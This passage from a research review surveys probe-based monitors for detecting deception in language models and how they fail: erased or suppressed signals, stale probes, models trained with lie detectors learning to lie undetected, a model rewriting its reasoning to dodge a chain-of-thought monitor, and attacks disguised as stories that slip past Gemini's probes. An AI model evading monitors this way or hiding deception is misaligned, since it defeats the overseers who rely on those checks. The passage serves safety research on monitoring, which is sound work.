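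A signal can also be easy to read without affecting behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, for example, steering along a perfect probe's direction almost never made the model truthful. Erasing such a signal would probably break the probe and leave the lying unchanged. Ying and colleagues' steering results also suggest that the best directions for reading truth are not the best for changing answers.

### A silenced output

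*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies what remains inside a network after training has silenced one of its outputs. The experiments use a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input has 16 features, most of them zero, but the hidden state has only four numbers, so features must share directions. In the main experiments, features A and B lie at opposite ends of the same axis.

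The network computes a score for B, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. Samanta and colleagues then trained it to keep B's output near zero while still reconstructing the other features. When training could change only the output layer, the AUROC of B's output for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring the earlier bias raised the AUROC to 0.820. The score had still ranked inputs with B above most others, but the lower bias had made nearly all the results negative, so the network replaced them all with zero.

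The recovery was incomplete. In a larger group of 100 models, the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false positive rate of about 1%. The information's survival is also unsurprising, since the hidden states could not change in this version. Still, the experiment shows that one number can cause an output to fall to chance.

Samanta and colleagues also tried taking the absolute value of the score. This made B's output much larger, but the new output responded more strongly to A than to B, with an AUROC of 0.159. A researcher who seems to have recovered a deception signal should likewise check that it doesn't respond more strongly to honest answers.

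With a smoother output function, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.853 to 0.851. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could therefore stop raising alarms even though it still ranked examples about as well as before.

When training could also change how the network computed its hidden states, much less information remained. The length of B's contribution to the hidden state fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The table gives the AUROC of new probes trained to detect B from the hidden state. The last column shows results with added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's typical size before suppression.

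| What suppression could change | Linear probe | Tree-based probe | Tree-based probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Hidden states too | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

The nonlinear tree-based probe could still detect B, but a little noise hid what remained. Such a trace would show that B had not been completely deleted, but it would be of little use to a monitor.

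B's contribution still shrank to 0.0025 when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty or reward for B's own. When they kept B at zero in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2000. B was unrelated to the other features, so it acted as noise in their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error from this noise grows with the square of B's contribution, so training shrinks that contribution.

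A trace of deception might fade in the same way during ordinary training, without anyone training against the monitor. This is a guess, because the experiment used a tiny network with independent features, and the paper does not claim that language models behave the same way. Deception is also related to many other things a language model represents, so training may preserve the signal.

The same network shows why removing one feature can damage another. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, with cosine ρ. A linear eraser that leaves u unchanged and maps v to zero must also map u − ρv to u. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²), and u has length 1, so the eraser stretches it by

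1 / √(1 − ρ²)

This factor is 2.3 when the cosine is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. When A and B lie on the same axis, no linear eraser can keep one and remove the other. LEACE reduced a readout of B to chance in these models, but it more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. If a language model represented deception and the writing of convincing villains along nearly the same direction, a developer could not use a linear edit to cleanly erase one and keep the other.

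### Erasers and probes that go out of date

Even a perfect projection can stop working if the model continues to train. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* for systems that compress images or speech and send the result to an untrusted receiver. A projection removes the directions that revealed a private attribute at the time of fitting, but further training can move the attribute into directions that the projection does not remove. Their system therefore refits LEACE every five passes through the training data, separately for each task label.

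A frozen probe also goes out of date, but more slowly. Suppose that honest and deceptive answers have means four units apart, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A researcher fits a projection and a probe to the difference between the means and freezes both. Further training then rotates this difference by an angle φ. The old projection leaves a difference of 4 sin φ for a new linear probe to find, while the old probe, used without the projection, still sees a difference of 4 cos φ. These are the resulting AUROCs:

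| Rotation | Old probe | New probe after the old projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| 10° | 0.997 | 0.688 |
| 37° | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.998 |

A 10-degree rotation causes a clear leak after erasure but hardly affects the monitor. The monitor's threshold is more sensitive to rotation than its AUROC. If the mean of the honest answers does not change, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch 95% of lies before rotation and 81% after a 37-degree rotation.

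Eid and colleagues mainly compared refitting a projection during training with fitting one after training had finished. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect smiling and the private attribute was gender, refitting gave 86.3% task accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the late projection. A linear probe for gender scored 53.8% with refitting and 50.2% with the late projection. This suggests that a network can adapt to an eraser if it trains with one. However, the late projection was already up to date, so the comparison does not test their argument about stale projections, and they did not measure how quickly a frozen projection goes out of date.

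The erasure may not have caused the low leakage. In a separate test, the researchers switched off all the privacy components, including LEACE. A nonlinear attacker identified gender with 55.3% accuracy with or without them, and task accuracy was slightly higher without them. Guessing gender from the smile label alone would have been 58.0% accurate.

### Training with a lie detector

The rotation in the calculation was arbitrary, but training that uses a monitor's output is a greater threat because it can favour whatever the monitor misses. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training had this weakness. The network learned to defeat the adversary it was trained against, but a newly trained classifier could still recover race.

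Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps produce the labels for training a language model. The labels usually favoured a lie over the truth unless the detector caught it. A model could do best by lying undetected, but it could also learn to be honest if undetected lies were hard to find. They used about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

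The result depended mainly on three things:

- **The detector's accuracy.** When a model learned from answers it generated itself, it lied in more than 85% of cases if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of its answers were lies.
- **Exploration.** Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy, probably because they had less opportunity to discover which lies would pass.
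- **Distance from an honest model.** A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model reduced lying. This mattered most when the detector was mediocre.

Most lies from the evasive models scored below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught these but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check for evasion. The newly trained attacker served the same purpose in the work on race and gender.

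Their detector always read the original model's hidden states, even when it scored text from a newly trained one, so the models must have evaded it by changing what they wrote. The experiment does not show whether a model would learn to change its own hidden states to evade a probe that reads them directly. It also covers only one dataset, with simulated labellers and lies that contradict information in the prompt.

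A similar problem arises with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The model then changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor.

### Probes in production

The most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product concerns cyberattacks, not deception. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with hacking. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe adds little cost because the model computes its hidden states anyway, whereas checking every request with a second language model could double the cost.

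A standard linear probe averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts that were mostly harmless code. For example, if 100 tokens of a malicious request each score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a long prompt gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. The probe that the researchers selected is a compromise. It passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with two linear probes and with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt:

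| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

For the last column, another Gemini model rewrote each attack as part of a story. The second linear probe missed the fewest of these, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. No monitor was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

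The researchers trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, reducing the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. As in the work on lie detection, adding the missing kind of example to the training data helped once researchers knew what was missing.

They also combined a probe with a language model. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. One combination of a probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

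A deception monitor could copy this design, but its developers would find labels harder to obtain. Cybersecurity experts can read a request and decide whether it is malicious, but someone labeling a lie needs to know what the model believes, which is often not clear from the text. Kramár and colleagues also tested their monitors only on users' prompts, while a deception monitor has to judge what the model writes.

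### How much to rely on linear monitors

Linear probes take little enough compute to run on every response, and they have relatively little capacity to overfit their training data. Small changes in the hidden states should not affect them much. They may also catch lies that look convincing in the text. Natarajan and colleagues almost always found a linear signal when they trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, so better training data may be enough to find a probe that works on more kinds. A monitor can be useful even if it misses some lies, because catching a few could expose a model that deceives repeatedly.

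The main objection is that those results come from kinds of lies the researchers already had examples of. Two earlier kinds of detector did no better than chance on Cooney and colleagues' models that had learned to lie through training. Other probes have rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies when the wording or the instructions changed. Combining several probes may not help, because probes trained on the same kind of data can all rely on the same confound. If deception depends on a combination of truth and context, a linear probe may be unable to detect it. The best overall monitor among Google's own short-prompt designs was not linear.

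The objection is much stronger against using linear probes to clear a model than against using them to raise alarms. An alarm can prompt a closer look by a person or a more expensive monitor, which limits the harm from a false positive. If a developer treats the absence of alarms as evidence of honesty, nobody reviews the unflagged responses, and lies the probe was never trained to recognise go unnoticed. A developer can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged responses in the same way, though very rare lies would still be easy to miss.
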